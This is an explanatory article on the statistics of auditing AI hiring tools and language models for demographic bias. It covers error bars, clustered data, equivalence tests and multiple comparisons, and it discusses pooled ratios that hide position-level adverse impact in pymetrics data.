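Suppose an audit combines 10 jobs with 10 pairs of names, making 100 prompts. The log impact ratio has a standard deviation of 0.10 from job to job, 0.05 from one pair of names to another, and 0.30 from run to run. If these sources of variation are independent, the variance of the average is

0.10² / jobs + 0.05² / name pairs + 0.30² / total runs

With a budget of 1,000 runs, the auditor could run each prompt ten times, which would give a standard error of 0.037. Using 100 jobs and running each prompt once would reduce the standard error to 0.021. An auditor who chose the first plan but calculated the standard error from reruns alone would report 0.009, about a quarter of the correct figure.

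Messing measured gaps like this in real evaluations. When another language model scores the answers, the result depends on which model scores them and how the prompt is worded. In two applications, standard errors that ignored those choices were 53% to 70% too small. Adding more test items made the intervals less trustworthy, because they narrowed around a value that still depended on one prompt and one scoring model.

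It is hard to guess in advance which source of variation will be largest. Wang compared many pairs of models on the same questions and typically found more prediction noise than data noise, so averaging several answers per question made much smaller differences detectable. An audit with matched names may be similar, since it also compares two results on the same material. In Messing's safety test, however, the choice of scoring model accounted for 44% of the variance of the average, and run-to-run noise for less than 0.5%. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase and colleagues (2026) attributed 11% of the variance in the originality of models' ideas, but 34% of the variance in the number of ideas, to rerunning the same prompt. Messing recommends running a small pilot that varies everything likely to vary in actual use, then taking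 more measurements where the pilot finds the most variation.

### Clustered choices

Choices made for the same job, or from the same list, tend to resemble each other. Statisticians call such a group a *cluster*, and measure the resemblance with the *intraclass correlation*, which is 0 if choices in a cluster are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are identical. With m choices per cluster and a correlation of r, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent choices by a factor called the *design effect*:

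1 + (m − 1) × r

If 2,000 choices fall into 100 clusters of 20, with a correlation of 0.2 within clusters, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 2,000 choices then carry as much information as about 417 independent ones, and the correct standard error is 2.2 times the one that assumes all the choices are independent.

Collecting more choices from the same clusters adds little precision. Collecting 10,000 choices instead of 2,000 from those 100 jobs would raise the effective number only from 417 to 481, and no amount would raise it above 500. Spreading the original 2,000 choices over 500 jobs, four to a job, would raise it to 1,250.

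For a ratio, the correlation that matters is in how far the model favors one group over the other. If the model passes more men and more women in the same proportion for a particular job, the change cancels when one rate is divided by the other. But if it favors men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs, each further list of engineers adds little information beyond the earlier ones.

Miller calculated how much allowing for clusters changed the standard error on three sets of test questions. It tripled the standard error on one set of reading questions that shared passages, and raised it by only 10% on another. On a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages, the standard error became 1.9 times as large. That set had 2,500 questions in clusters of ten, so the increase implies a correlation of about 0.28 within clusters.

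Biologists call the mistake of ignoring clusters *pseudoreplication*. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, illustrates it with two rats measured ten times each. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of about 0.0000003 for the difference between the rats' average and the population's, while correctly treating them as two rats gives 0.29. With ten observations in each of two groups and a correlation of 0.30, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one 37% of the time. Lazic found the mistake in 12% of the papers in one journal issue and couldn't tell for another 36% because they reported too little. The same problem arises with He's undefined "replicates".

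### Resampling whole pools

The design effect is awkward to apply to a ratio computed from rotated names and lists of different sizes. A *cluster bootstrap* works for such ratios and requires little algebra. Suppose an audit used 200 job advertisements, with eight candidate lists for each.

1. Draw 200 advertisements at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and keep all eight lists for every advertisement drawn.
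2. Add up the selections and calculate the ratio.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the ratios.

Keeping the lists together preserves any correlation they have. If the analyst drew individual choices instead, the bootstrap would treat them as independent and the interval would usually be too narrow.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, but makes an exception for complicated sampling schemes and estimators. A ratio of totals from rotated lists probably qualifies.

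The method can't correct for having too few clusters. With only five jobs, a bootstrap interval for an average is roughly a third too narrow, however many candidates each job had. In simulations with clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard adjustment for clusters also fails in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters explicitly worked at every sample size they tried.

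The bootstrap also measures only the variation from whatever is resampled. If the audit used the same ten names throughout, resampling advertisements produces an interval that applies only to those ten names. An unusual association with one of them would affect every resample, so the error bar would not reflect it.

### Averages of ratios

Impact ratios of 0.5 and 2 average to 1 on the log scale, like the earlier pair of 0.75 and 1.33, but their ordinary mean is 1.25. A third way to combine results is to add up the counts first and then calculate a single ratio.

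| | Women selected | Men selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Job B | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 2.00 |
| Both jobs | 18 of 110 | 24 of 110 | 0.75 |

The same data therefore give 1.25, 1 or 0.75. The log average gives both jobs equal weight, so it suits a question about the model's average bias across jobs. The ratio of totals suits a question about the applicants as a whole, most of whom applied for job A. The ordinary mean of 1.25 is hard to defend, because averaging the men's ratios (2 and 0.5) also gives 1.25, as though each sex had an advantage over the other.

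Chance alone can produce the same absurd result. Suppose a fair model repeatedly picks 10 candidates at random from 10 women and 10 men. The women's impact ratio is 1 when it picks five women, 1.5 when it picks six and 0.67 when it picks four. Leaving out the roughly 1 in 185,000 lists where it picks no men and the ratio is infinite, the mean is 1.13 rather than 1. Adding more lists shrinks the standard error but leaves the mean near 1.13, so a fair model eventually seems to have a highly significant bias.

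The SRR is safer here because the pool share and the number of places are the same on every list, so only the numerator varies, and the women's SRRs average to 1. Logarithms also balance out, but they are undefined on any list where one group has no selections. Analysts sometimes add half a selection to every count to avoid this, which pulls results from short lists toward parity. Adding up the counts first and using a cluster bootstrap for the interval avoids both the undefined logarithms and the pull toward parity.

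### Reading plotted bars

Error bars look the same whether they show a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% interval, but these quantities can differ greatly. For example, if the average ratio over 900 independent lists is 1.00 with a standard error of 0.01, the standard deviation among the lists is 0.30, so ratios of 0.7 and 1.3 on single lists would not be unusual.

An error bar that extends one standard error either side of the average is roughly a 68% confidence interval. With only three observations, it is a 58% interval, according to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*. By a rule of thumb in *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs*, an average of at least ten measurements differs significantly from a fixed value, such as a ratio of 1, if it is more than about two standard errors away. A one-standard-error bar that just misses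 1 is therefore weak evidence of a disparity.

According to an author checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), researchers should state which source of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show standard deviations or standard errors. The checklist also includes a warning against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values. Bars for ratios should usually be asymmetric, like the interval from 0.59 to 1.09 around 0.80.

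Comparing two bars is harder than comparing one with a line, because two groups can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. The fair housing article gives an example with rejection rates of 60% among 200 people and 48% among 257. The first interval reaches down to 53.2% and the second up to 54.1%, so they overlap, but the interval for the difference between the rates starts at 2.9 percentage points, which excludes zero. When two estimates are independent and have equal bars, the bar for their difference is only about 1.4 times as long as each, rather than twice. Many people assume that overlap means there is no significant difference, and *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* reports that most scientists got this wrong in several informal polls.

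The women's and men's SRRs from the same list are an exception, because when one rises the other falls. The standard error of their difference is therefore the sum of their standard errors, so if the 95% bars overlap, the difference isn't significant. If the bars show one standard error, the gap between them has to be at least as wide as the two standard errors combined for the difference to be significant. But overlap doesn't show that the model treats the groups equally. If a model selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the 95% intervals overlap, yet the results are compatible with women having only 59% of the men's chance of being selected.

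## When does "not significant" mean parity?

A non-significant result never establishes parity on its own. It means the data are compatible with a ratio of exactly 1, but they may also be compatible with a ratio of 0.8. An auditor who wants to claim near-parity needs an equivalence test.

Audits often use one test to answer three questions that need separate ones.

| Question | Suitable test | What a small p-value supports |
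|---|---|---|
| Does a group's ratio differ from 1? | One-sample test on log ratios | The ratio is not exactly 1 |
| Do two groups differ from each other? | Paired or permutation test, or a z-test if decisions are independent | The selection rates are not equal |
| Is the difference negligible? | Equivalence test | The ratio is inside the declared range |

### Testing a ratio against 1

Suppose an auditor has women's impact ratios from 25 unrelated jobs. The one-sample test takes the logarithm of each ratio, which turns parity into 0, and divides the mean of the logarithms by its standard error. If the mean is −0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.15, the standard error is 0.15/√25 = 0.03 and the test statistic is −2.0. With 25 jobs, that gives a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

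The average ratio, converted back from logarithms, is 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 1.00. "No significant difference" would be a poor summary, because the data fit a ratio of 0.89 just as well as they fit parity. Both values are the same distance from the average on the log scale.

The test treats each job as one independent observation, so several lists for the same job should first be combined into a single ratio. It also works better on impact ratios than on SRRs from short lists. For the fair model that picked 10 candidates at random from 10 women and 10 men, the logarithms of the women's SRRs average about −0.03, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.97. With enough lists, a test on those logarithms would wrongly show bias against women, and the same test on the men's SRRs would show bias against men.

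### The z-test in US practice

US employment analysts usually test the gap between two selection rates instead. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, did this for positions screened by the hiring-software company pymetrics. With s for a group's selection rate and n for its number of applicants, their test is

p̂ = (s_a n_a + s_b n_b) / (n_a + n_b)

z = (s_a − s_b) / √( p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n_a + 1/n_b) )

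Here p̂ is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The test pools them because it starts by assuming that both have the same underlying rate. A z of 1.96 or more in either direction is significant at the 0.05 level. OFCCP's 2020 rules used nearly the same criterion, a gap of at least two standard errors, according to *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases*.

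The tool that selected 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men has an impact ratio of 0.80. Its p̂ is 0.45, z is −1.42 and the p-value is 0.16, so the ratio is not significantly different from 1.

The formula assumes that decisions are independent. This is fairly reasonable within a single pymetrics position, because the model recommended everyone who scored above 0.5, so one applicant's success didn't reduce another's chances. It is less reasonable across positions, because some people applied more than once and pymetrics reused their results from its assessment games for up to 330 days. If clustering makes the true standard error 2.2 times the formula's, as in the earlier example of 100 jobs, a z of 3 falls to about 1.4.

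### Low power

*Power* is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size. Collins and Morris (2008) compared several tests in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small* and found that all had low power in small samples. The z-test performed reasonably well unless the sample was extremely small. They advised against two common alternatives, Fisher's exact test and the chi-square test with Yates's correction, because both were too conservative and had substantially less power.

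Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 40% for women and 50% for men. With 30 applicants of each sex, the z-test has about a 12% chance of a significant result. With 100 of each, the chance is 29%. An 80% chance, a common target, requires about 390 of each.

Even large employers can fall short of that for a minority group. The average position in the pymetrics data received 2,404 applications, but many applicants did not report their race. If a position of that size matched the dataset's overall shares, about 86 applicants would have identified as Black and 342 as White. If the true selection rates were 40% and 50%, the test would miss the disparity about 60% of the time, so someone who reads "not significant" as "fair" would judge most of these positions fair.

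### Two SRRs from one pool

Comparing women's and men's SRRs as if they came from separate samples produces the opposite error, too many significant results. In a balanced pool, the two SRRs add up to 2, so each one determines the other.

Suppose the SRRs are 1.03 for men and 0.97 for women, each with a standard error of 0.02. The formula for independent samples gives the difference a standard error of √(0.02² + 0.02²) = 0.028, so the difference of 0.06 appears significant, with a p-value of 0.03. But the two ratios aren't independent, because when one rises, the other falls. The correct standard error is therefore the sum, 0.04, which is 1.41 times as large, and the correct p-value is 0.13. An auditor who uses the formula for independent samples will find a significant difference about 17% of the time when the model is fair, instead of 5%.

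The correct test gives the same result as testing the women's SRR against 1, since 0.03/0.02 and 0.06/0.04 are both 1.5. The formula for independent samples errs most in a balanced pool, where it is off by a factor of 1.41. The factor falls to 1.26 when the minority is 25% of the pool and to 1.05 when it is 5%.

Ignoring dependence can also hide a difference. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) examined car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois. One of its tests compared two statistical models fitted to the same quotes, to see whether a measure of local risk was acting as a stand-in for race. The two models' estimates were positively correlated, so treating them as independent made the standard error of their difference about 12 times too large. No company had a significant result with the inflated standard error, but all 34 did after it was corrected.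 For 16 of them, the shift also exceeded a 10% threshold.

### Pairing the same candidate

A name-swap audit calls for a paired test, which compares each candidate's two outcomes directly. If b candidates succeed only under the first name and c only under the second, McNemar's test calculates

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Candidates with the same outcome under both names drop out.

Matching can greatly improve precision. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of identical candidate profiles, one with a distinctively White name and the other with a distinctively Black name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. GPT-4o-mini advanced 381 candidates only under the White name and 527 only under the Black name. McNemar's test gives a z of −4.8 and a p-value of about one in a million. The pooled z-test, which ignores the pairing, gives a z of −1.3 and a p-value of 0.18.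 Matching reduced the standard error by a factor of 3.6, as much as collecting 13 times as many profiles would have.

The unpaired formula can therefore give a badly wrong sample size for an audit. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which is about accuracy rather than fairness, found that basing the calculation on how many answers changed altered the required sample size by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7.

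Pairing gains precision only if the two outcomes tend to agree, which they cannot do when a model must choose one of two résumés.

McNemar's test suits yes-or-no decisions about single candidates. For lists with many candidates, a *permutation test* is more flexible. Suppose an audit has two versions of each list, with the male and female names swapped in the second.

1. Calculate the impact ratio from all the lists.
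2. For each job, toss a coin. On heads, exchange the labels "male" and "female" on all that job's results.
3. Recalculate the ratio, and repeat the process 10,000 times.
4. The p-value is the share of recalculated ratios at least as far from 1, on the log scale, as the original.

If the names make no difference, swapping the group labels should change the ratio only by chance. Swapping them for a whole job at once preserves the similarity among that job's lists. But an audit with very few jobs can't reach significance this way. Five jobs allow only 32 combinations of labels, and reversing every label gives a ratio equally far from 1, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

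### Testing whether a difference is negligible

In an ordinary test, the auditor assumes there is no difference and looks for evidence against that assumption. In an equivalence test, the auditor instead assumes the difference is too large to ignore. The usual version is *two one-sided tests* (TOST). One tests whether the ratio is above the lower limit of the negligible range, and the other whether it is below the upper limit. The auditor can claim equivalence only if both p-values are below 0.05.

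Suppose a group's SRR is 0.97 with a standard error of 0.04. It is 0.75 standard errors from parity, so the ordinary p-value is 0.45, which is nowhere near significant. If the negligible range is 0.95 to 1.05, the two tests are

- against 0.95: (0.97 − 0.95)/0.04 = 0.5, p = 0.31
- against 1.05: (1.05 − 0.97)/0.04 = 2.0, p = 0.02

The ratio is convincingly below 1.05, but it could easily be below 0.95, so the result does not establish equivalence.

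As a shortcut, the ratio passes both tests if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the range. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at its own end of the range. Here the interval runs from 0.90 to 1.04, which fits inside 0.80 to 1.25 but not inside 0.95 to 1.05. The result therefore supports the claim that the ratio is between 0.80 and 1.25, but not the claim that it is within 5% of parity.

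A range of 0.80 to 1.25 is lenient for an SRR. In a balanced pool, the SRR interval from 0.90 to 1.04 corresponds to impact ratios from 0.83 to 1.07, so the lower end is closer to the four-fifths mark than 0.90 makes it look.

With a standard error of 0.04, no result could have passed the narrower test, because the 90% interval is 0.13 wide and has to fit inside a range only 0.10 wide. For a perfectly fair model to have an 80% chance of passing, the standard error would have to be about 0.017, which requires five to six times as much data. An auditor should do this calculation before starting an audit.

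Combining the two kinds of test separates results that an ordinary test lumps together. These examples use a range of 0.95 to 1.05.

| Ratio (standard error) | 90% interval | Significantly different from 1? | Conclusion about the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 (0.04) | 0.90 to 1.04 | No | Undecided |
| 0.99 (0.02) | 0.96 to 1.02 | No | Inside |
| 0.99 (0.002) | 0.987 to 0.993 | Yes | Inside |
| 0.95 (0.02) | 0.92 to 0.98 | Yes | Undecided |
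| 0.90 (0.02) | 0.87 to 0.93 | Yes | Outside |

Huang and Hooker build an audit procedure on this distinction, with verdicts of "pass", "fail" and "insufficient information". They argue that equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the firm that controls the system. A vendor can improve its chance of a clean result on an ordinary test by collecting less data, whereas less data makes it less likely to pass an equivalence test. But a small employer with a perfectly fair tool may never have enough applicants to pass, so regulators who adopted the method would need a policy for undecided cases.

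### Significant but negligible

With enough data, even a ratio of 0.99 becomes highly significant. If a tool selects 50% of a million men and 49.5% of a million women, the p-value is about one in a trillion. The test correctly shows that the rates differ, but the p-value depends on the number of decisions as well as the size of the gap.

In the study by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini favored Black names by 0.61 percentage points and advanced about 48% of candidates. The impact ratio for White names is therefore about 0.99, with a 90% interval from roughly 0.98 to 0.99. The difference is highly significant, but the ratio still passes an equivalence test with a range of 0.95 to 1.05.

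Whether a model passes an equivalence test still depends on which ratio is tested. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model in the study, advanced 91% of candidates and favored White names by 2.12 points. The impact ratio for Black names is about 0.98, which would pass the same equivalence test. But the model rejected Black names about 1.27 times as often as White names, which would fail an equivalence test on the rejection ratio.

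### Equivalence tests in recent audits

A few audits from 2025 and 2026 have used equivalence tests, with very different ways of setting the range.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models job applications, credit files and emergency medical cases that differed only in the person's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. They then tested for equivalence in hiring, using limits taken from disparities reported in an earlier study. The limits were 0.090 points on a five-point rating scale and 0.067 positions in a ranking of four candidates.

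The models rated Black job applicants 0.047 points higher than White ones. The upper end of the 90% interval was 0.084, inside the limit, so the gap passed the equivalence test. When tested alone, without the correction, the gap's difference from zero also just reached significance. The models therefore probably gave Black applicants a small advantage, smaller than the one in the earlier study.

The hiring rankings initially failed the equivalence test. With 150 ranking tasks per model, the data could not exclude a penalty of up to 0.174 positions. After the researchers added 600 more tasks, that bound fell to 0.052 and the rankings passed. The researchers did not add tasks to the lending and medical rankings, where the smallest gaps they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions. All three rankings showed "no significant difference", but only the hiring data excluded a penalty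 as large as 0.067 positions.

They disclose that they decided to collect the extra hiring data after seeing the first estimate. Adding data until a test passes can produce false passes, although fixing the limit beforehand prevents the more obvious form of cheating. They also added artificial disparities to the medical rankings to check whether the analysis would recover them. It reliably detected disparities of 0.25 and 0.50, but not of 0.05 or 0.10, so the check does little to show that the analysis would detect gaps near 0.067.

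Huang and Hooker required both a price ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 and a dollar gap of no more than 5% of the average premium. All 34 insurers failed. One of them, Garrison, would have passed with the ratio limit alone, since its 90% interval for the ratio ran from 1.08 to 1.11. But drivers in zip codes with a nonwhite majority paid $34 more a year than drivers in comparably risky white ones, which exceeded the dollar limit of $18.51.

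*Relative Bias* (2025) instead bases its limit on how much a set of baseline models vary. Passing shows only that a model is similar to the baseline models, which may be biased too.

Equivalence tests can also show whether an audit is still valid. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to make investment decisions about a startup in September 2025 and again a year later, varying the founder's name and university. The study measured nine effects of gender, origin and education. When the analysis treated founder names as the independent units and corrected for multiple tests, none of the nine had changed significantly on its own, not even the advantage for French names, which fell from 0.30 standard deviations to zero. But a joint test of all nine changes was significant. Equivalence tests showed that five of the changes were smaller than 0.20 standard deviations, but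 did not show that any was smaller than 0.10.

An auditor can also report the narrowest range that the data would support, rather than committing to a single range. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own workings, does this. For the SRR of 0.97 with a standard error of 0.04, that range would be about 0.90 to 1.11. Readers can then compare it with the range they consider negligible.

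### Many comparisons

An audit that tests many groups, jobs or models will find some significant differences by chance. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. It makes even one false positive unlikely, but it misses many real differences.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg correction* limits the expected share of false positives among the results the auditor reports. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold of 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. The largest p-value at or below its threshold counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones.

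Suppose six of ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.030 and 0.045, and the other four give p-values above 0.20. The first six thresholds are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and 0.030. The fourth p-value is the last one below its threshold, so the first four results are significant. Six would be significant without a correction, and only two with Bonferroni.

Bommasani and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the pymetrics positions. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the z-test was significant.

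| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Chance could plausibly explain the 1.9% for White applicants, but not the 17.6% for Black applicants. For Hispanic applicants, the correction reduces the number of positions from 46 to about 6. The other 40 or so still have ratios below 0.8. The correction doesn't establish parity for them, only that the evidence for each is too weak to report with confidence among so many tests. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to an enforcement agency, which can investigate individual employers further.

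Corrections for multiple comparisons make it even riskier to treat "not significant" as parity. Adding irrelevant comparisons usually makes it harder for the important ones to reach significance, so a vendor who counted every nonsignificant result as a pass could benefit from running more tests. Equivalence tests avoid this problem when the claim is that every group's ratio is within the range, because every group has to pass and extra groups only make that harder. That claim needs no correction, but the vendor would need one if they reported only the groups that passed.

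### Comparing models by their significance

Finding a significant bias in model A but not in model B does not show that A is more biased than B. In the study by Gao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash favored Black names by 0.37 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.04. Claude 3 Haiku favored them by 0.35 points, which was not significant. The models differ by 0.02 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.27 points if their results are independent. Claude 3 Haiku also advanced far fewer candidates (25% versus 40%), so its impact ratio is further from 1 than Gemini's.

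*The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006) describes this common mistake, which can occur even when the p-values aren't close to 0.05. A blog post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), compares p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, which most people would regard as no evidence and strong evidence. They correspond to estimates 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If two identical experiments produced them, the difference between the estimates would be only about 1.1 times its standard error, giving a p-value of 0.28.

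The correct way to compare two models is to test the difference between their log ratios directly. If the models judged different candidates, the auditor subtracts one log ratio from the other and divides the result by √(SE_A² + SE_B²), where SE is each log ratio's standard error. If they judged the same candidates, the auditor can account for the pairing by resampling the candidates and recalculating the difference each time.

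Direct tests sometimes confirm a difference between models. GPT-4o-mini's 0.61-point preference for Black names and GPT-5.4-mini's 0.14-point preference differ with a p-value of about 0.03, again assuming independence. But 14 models make 91 possible pairs, so an auditor searching for differences would also need to correct for the number of comparisons. Two models can also differ significantly from each other when neither differs significantly from parity. For example, ratios of 1.07 and 0.93, whose logs each have a standard error of 0.04, differ with a p-value of 0.01.

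### The claim about balanced pools

Because the results in balanced pools were not significant, He concluded that language models "do not exhibit a gender-based selection bias when gender representation is balanced". The test supports only the weaker claim that the experiment did not detect such a bias. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models for hiring, likewise warns that an absence of significant findings does not make a model neutral.

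The experiment may still have been large enough to support something close to He's conclusion. If it used all 660 articles, each with a balanced pool of 20 references, the model would have seen 13,200 references under both male and female names. Suppose that, for 20% of these references, the model picked the reference under one gender of name but not the other. If those changes were independent, the impact ratio would have a standard error of about 0.008 and a 90% interval of 1.3% either side of the estimate. GPT-4o's average preference for men in unbalanced pools, a ratio of about 1.05, would then be about six standard errors from parity. Failing to detect a preference for men in balanced pools would be good evidence that it was weaker there.

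If the standard error was 0.03 instead, a preference of 1.05 would be less than two standard errors from parity, and the test could easily have missed it. Readers can't tell which standard error applies, because the paper marks the balanced comparisons "ns" without giving intervals or NSDs.

Two further tests would help. The first would compare GPT-4o's log ratio in balanced pools directly with its log ratio in unbalanced ones. A significant result in one and a non-significant result in the other does not show that the two ratios differ. The second would be an equivalence test with a range narrow enough to exclude GPT-4o's usual preference. A range of 0.95 to 1.05 would be too wide, because that preference is at the edge of the range. A range of 0.98 to 1.02 would be narrow enough, but even with a standard error of 0.008, the model would pass only if its estimated ratio was within about 0.7%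 of parity.

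## Can an average near 1 hide unequal treatment?

Yes, an overall ratio can meet the usual standard even when many of the individual jobs behind it do not. Bommasani and colleagues found this in deployed hiring software when they analyzed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by models from one vendor, pymetrics, between December 2018 and December 2022. When they pooled all positions, every racial group passed the four-fifths rule. Of the positions tested individually, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants.

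### What pooling hid at pymetrics

Applicants to a pymetrics client play online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role from random people in its database. The model then either recommends each applicant or doesn't. The pooled figures combine the decisions of 555 such models.

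| Group | Pooled selection rate | Ratio to White rate | Positions with adverse impact | Group's applications sent to those positions | Missing recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1,519 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 647 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% | 14.7% | 29,320 |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% | 25.9% | 11,513 |

The last three columns cover only positions that still showed adverse impact after the correction for multiple tests.

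The last column shows how many more recommendations each group would have received if its applicants to the flagged positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group. Dividing these numbers by the number of applications involved gives the average gap in the flagged positions, which was about 29 percentage points for Black applicants and 25 for Asian applicants. The pooled gaps with White applicants were only 6 points for Black applicants and 5 for Asian applicants.

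The 11,513 missing recommendations equal 7.4% of all applications from Black applicants, which is more than their pooled gap of 5.8 points, so something must have offset part of the shortfall. Black applicants may have done better than White applicants at other positions, or they may have applied more often to positions where most applicants were recommended.

Overall ratios for each occupation hid nearly as much unequal treatment as the ratios for all positions pooled together. In business and financial jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.83, but 13.9% of positions showed adverse impact against them. Only architecture and engineering had overall ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and these were based on at most ten positions each.

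Splitting the data by position doesn't always reveal a problem. The pooled ratio for gender was close to 1, which was a fair summary of most positions, since only 17 showed adverse impact against women and one showed it against men.

*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) is a summary the study's authors wrote for Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. It says that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants applied to positions that discriminated against their group. In the paper, those figures are shares of applications, and the shares of applicants are higher, at 31% and 19%, because some people applied more than once.

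### Why the vendor reached a different answer

In 2023, researchers from pymetrics published their own analysis of selection rates and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US standards. A later analysis by Bommasani and colleagues disagrees because it treats each position as a separate hiring process, while the pymetrics analysis treats all the positions as one. When Bommasani and colleagues pooled the data, they got the same result as pymetrics.

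The second approach is closer to US practice, which assesses adverse impact job by job, and to what applicants experience. As Stanford HAI illustrates, a tool might often recommend Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. The warehouse recommendations would improve the average but would not help an applicant who wanted to work in finance.

An auditor who follows New York City's rules could make the same mistake. The rules let a vendor supply historical data from several employers, and the city's worked example seems to merge all of it before calculating the ratios. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure each position separately.

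About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the analysis includes only positions where at least 30 people did, so the researchers could test 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. They expect that this led them to undercount adverse impact, but people who report their race may also differ from those who don't, which could bias a ratio in either direction. They also had no independent measure of qualifications, so they can't tell from the data whether the models rejected people who would have done the job well.

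Even if the ratio is fair at every position, it can hide one kind of harm, because group rates don't show whether the same individuals are rejected repeatedly. Of the people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 42%, about 3% would have been rejected for all four.

### Two ways to reach a total of 1

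The simplest way is for opposite preferences to cancel.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Nursing | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.50 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Women got as many places as men overall, but a woman who applied for the engineering job had two thirds of a man's chance of getting it, and a man who applied for the nursing job had two thirds of a woman's.

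An overall ratio of 1 can also hide a disadvantage that one group faces in every job. In the next example, women are selected at a lower rate than men for both jobs, but most women apply for the job that is easier to get.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 160 of 200 | 360 of 600 | 0.75 |
| Finance | 320 of 800 | 120 of 400 | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 480 of 1,000 | 480 of 1,000 | 1.00 |

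Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*. Averaging the ratios from the separate jobs, instead of adding up the counts, avoids it and gives 0.75. This doesn't work for the engineering and nursing example, where averaging on the log scale still gives 1. To detect cancellation, an auditor has to check how much the ratios vary between jobs.

One measure of that variation is the *index of dissimilarity*. It is the share of one sex's selections that would have to move to a different job for men and women to have the same distribution across jobs. In the first table, engineering accounts for 40% of the women selected and 60% of the men, so the index is 20%.

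### Language models and stereotyped jobs

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, used this index to audit six open language models. They showed each model 332,044 job ads from an Indian government portal and asked whether "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", described as equally qualified, should get an interview. Since each pair has one woman and one man, women's SRR is twice the share of ads for which the model picks the woman.

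Llama-3.1 was the most balanced model. It picked the woman 41% of the time overall, a selection rate ratio of 0.82, but 31% of the time for construction jobs (0.62) and 50% for personal care jobs (1.00). An auditor who tested only personal care jobs would have found parity.

A model assigns a probability to each answer, so the researchers then forced parity by moving each model's cutoff for picking the woman until it picked her for exactly half of the ads. This made every model's SRR 1, but the index of dissimilarity across detailed occupations still ranged from 21% for Granite and Qwen to 38% for Gemma. Llama-3.1's was about 25%. Choosing by coin toss would also produce some dissimilarity, because small occupations would come out uneven by chance, but with this many ads it would be no more than about 4%.

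Even when the models were made to pick women and men equally often, they picked them for jobs with different pay. The jobs for which Llama-3.1 picked women had advertised wages about 9% lower than those for which it picked men. For Gemma, they were nearly 50% lower. Llama-3, by contrast, picked women for better-paid jobs.

An average can also hide a strong preference for one position in the prompt, which some of the models had. Ministral picked the woman for 1.4% of ads when the prompt listed the candidates in one order and for 99.9% in the other. Its SRR for women, averaged over both orders, is 1.01. That average is a reasonable estimate of its gender preference, but an employer who always listed the man and the woman in the same order would interview almost nobody of one sex. Llama-3.1's result hardly changed with the order, so its pattern across occupations is more trustworthy.

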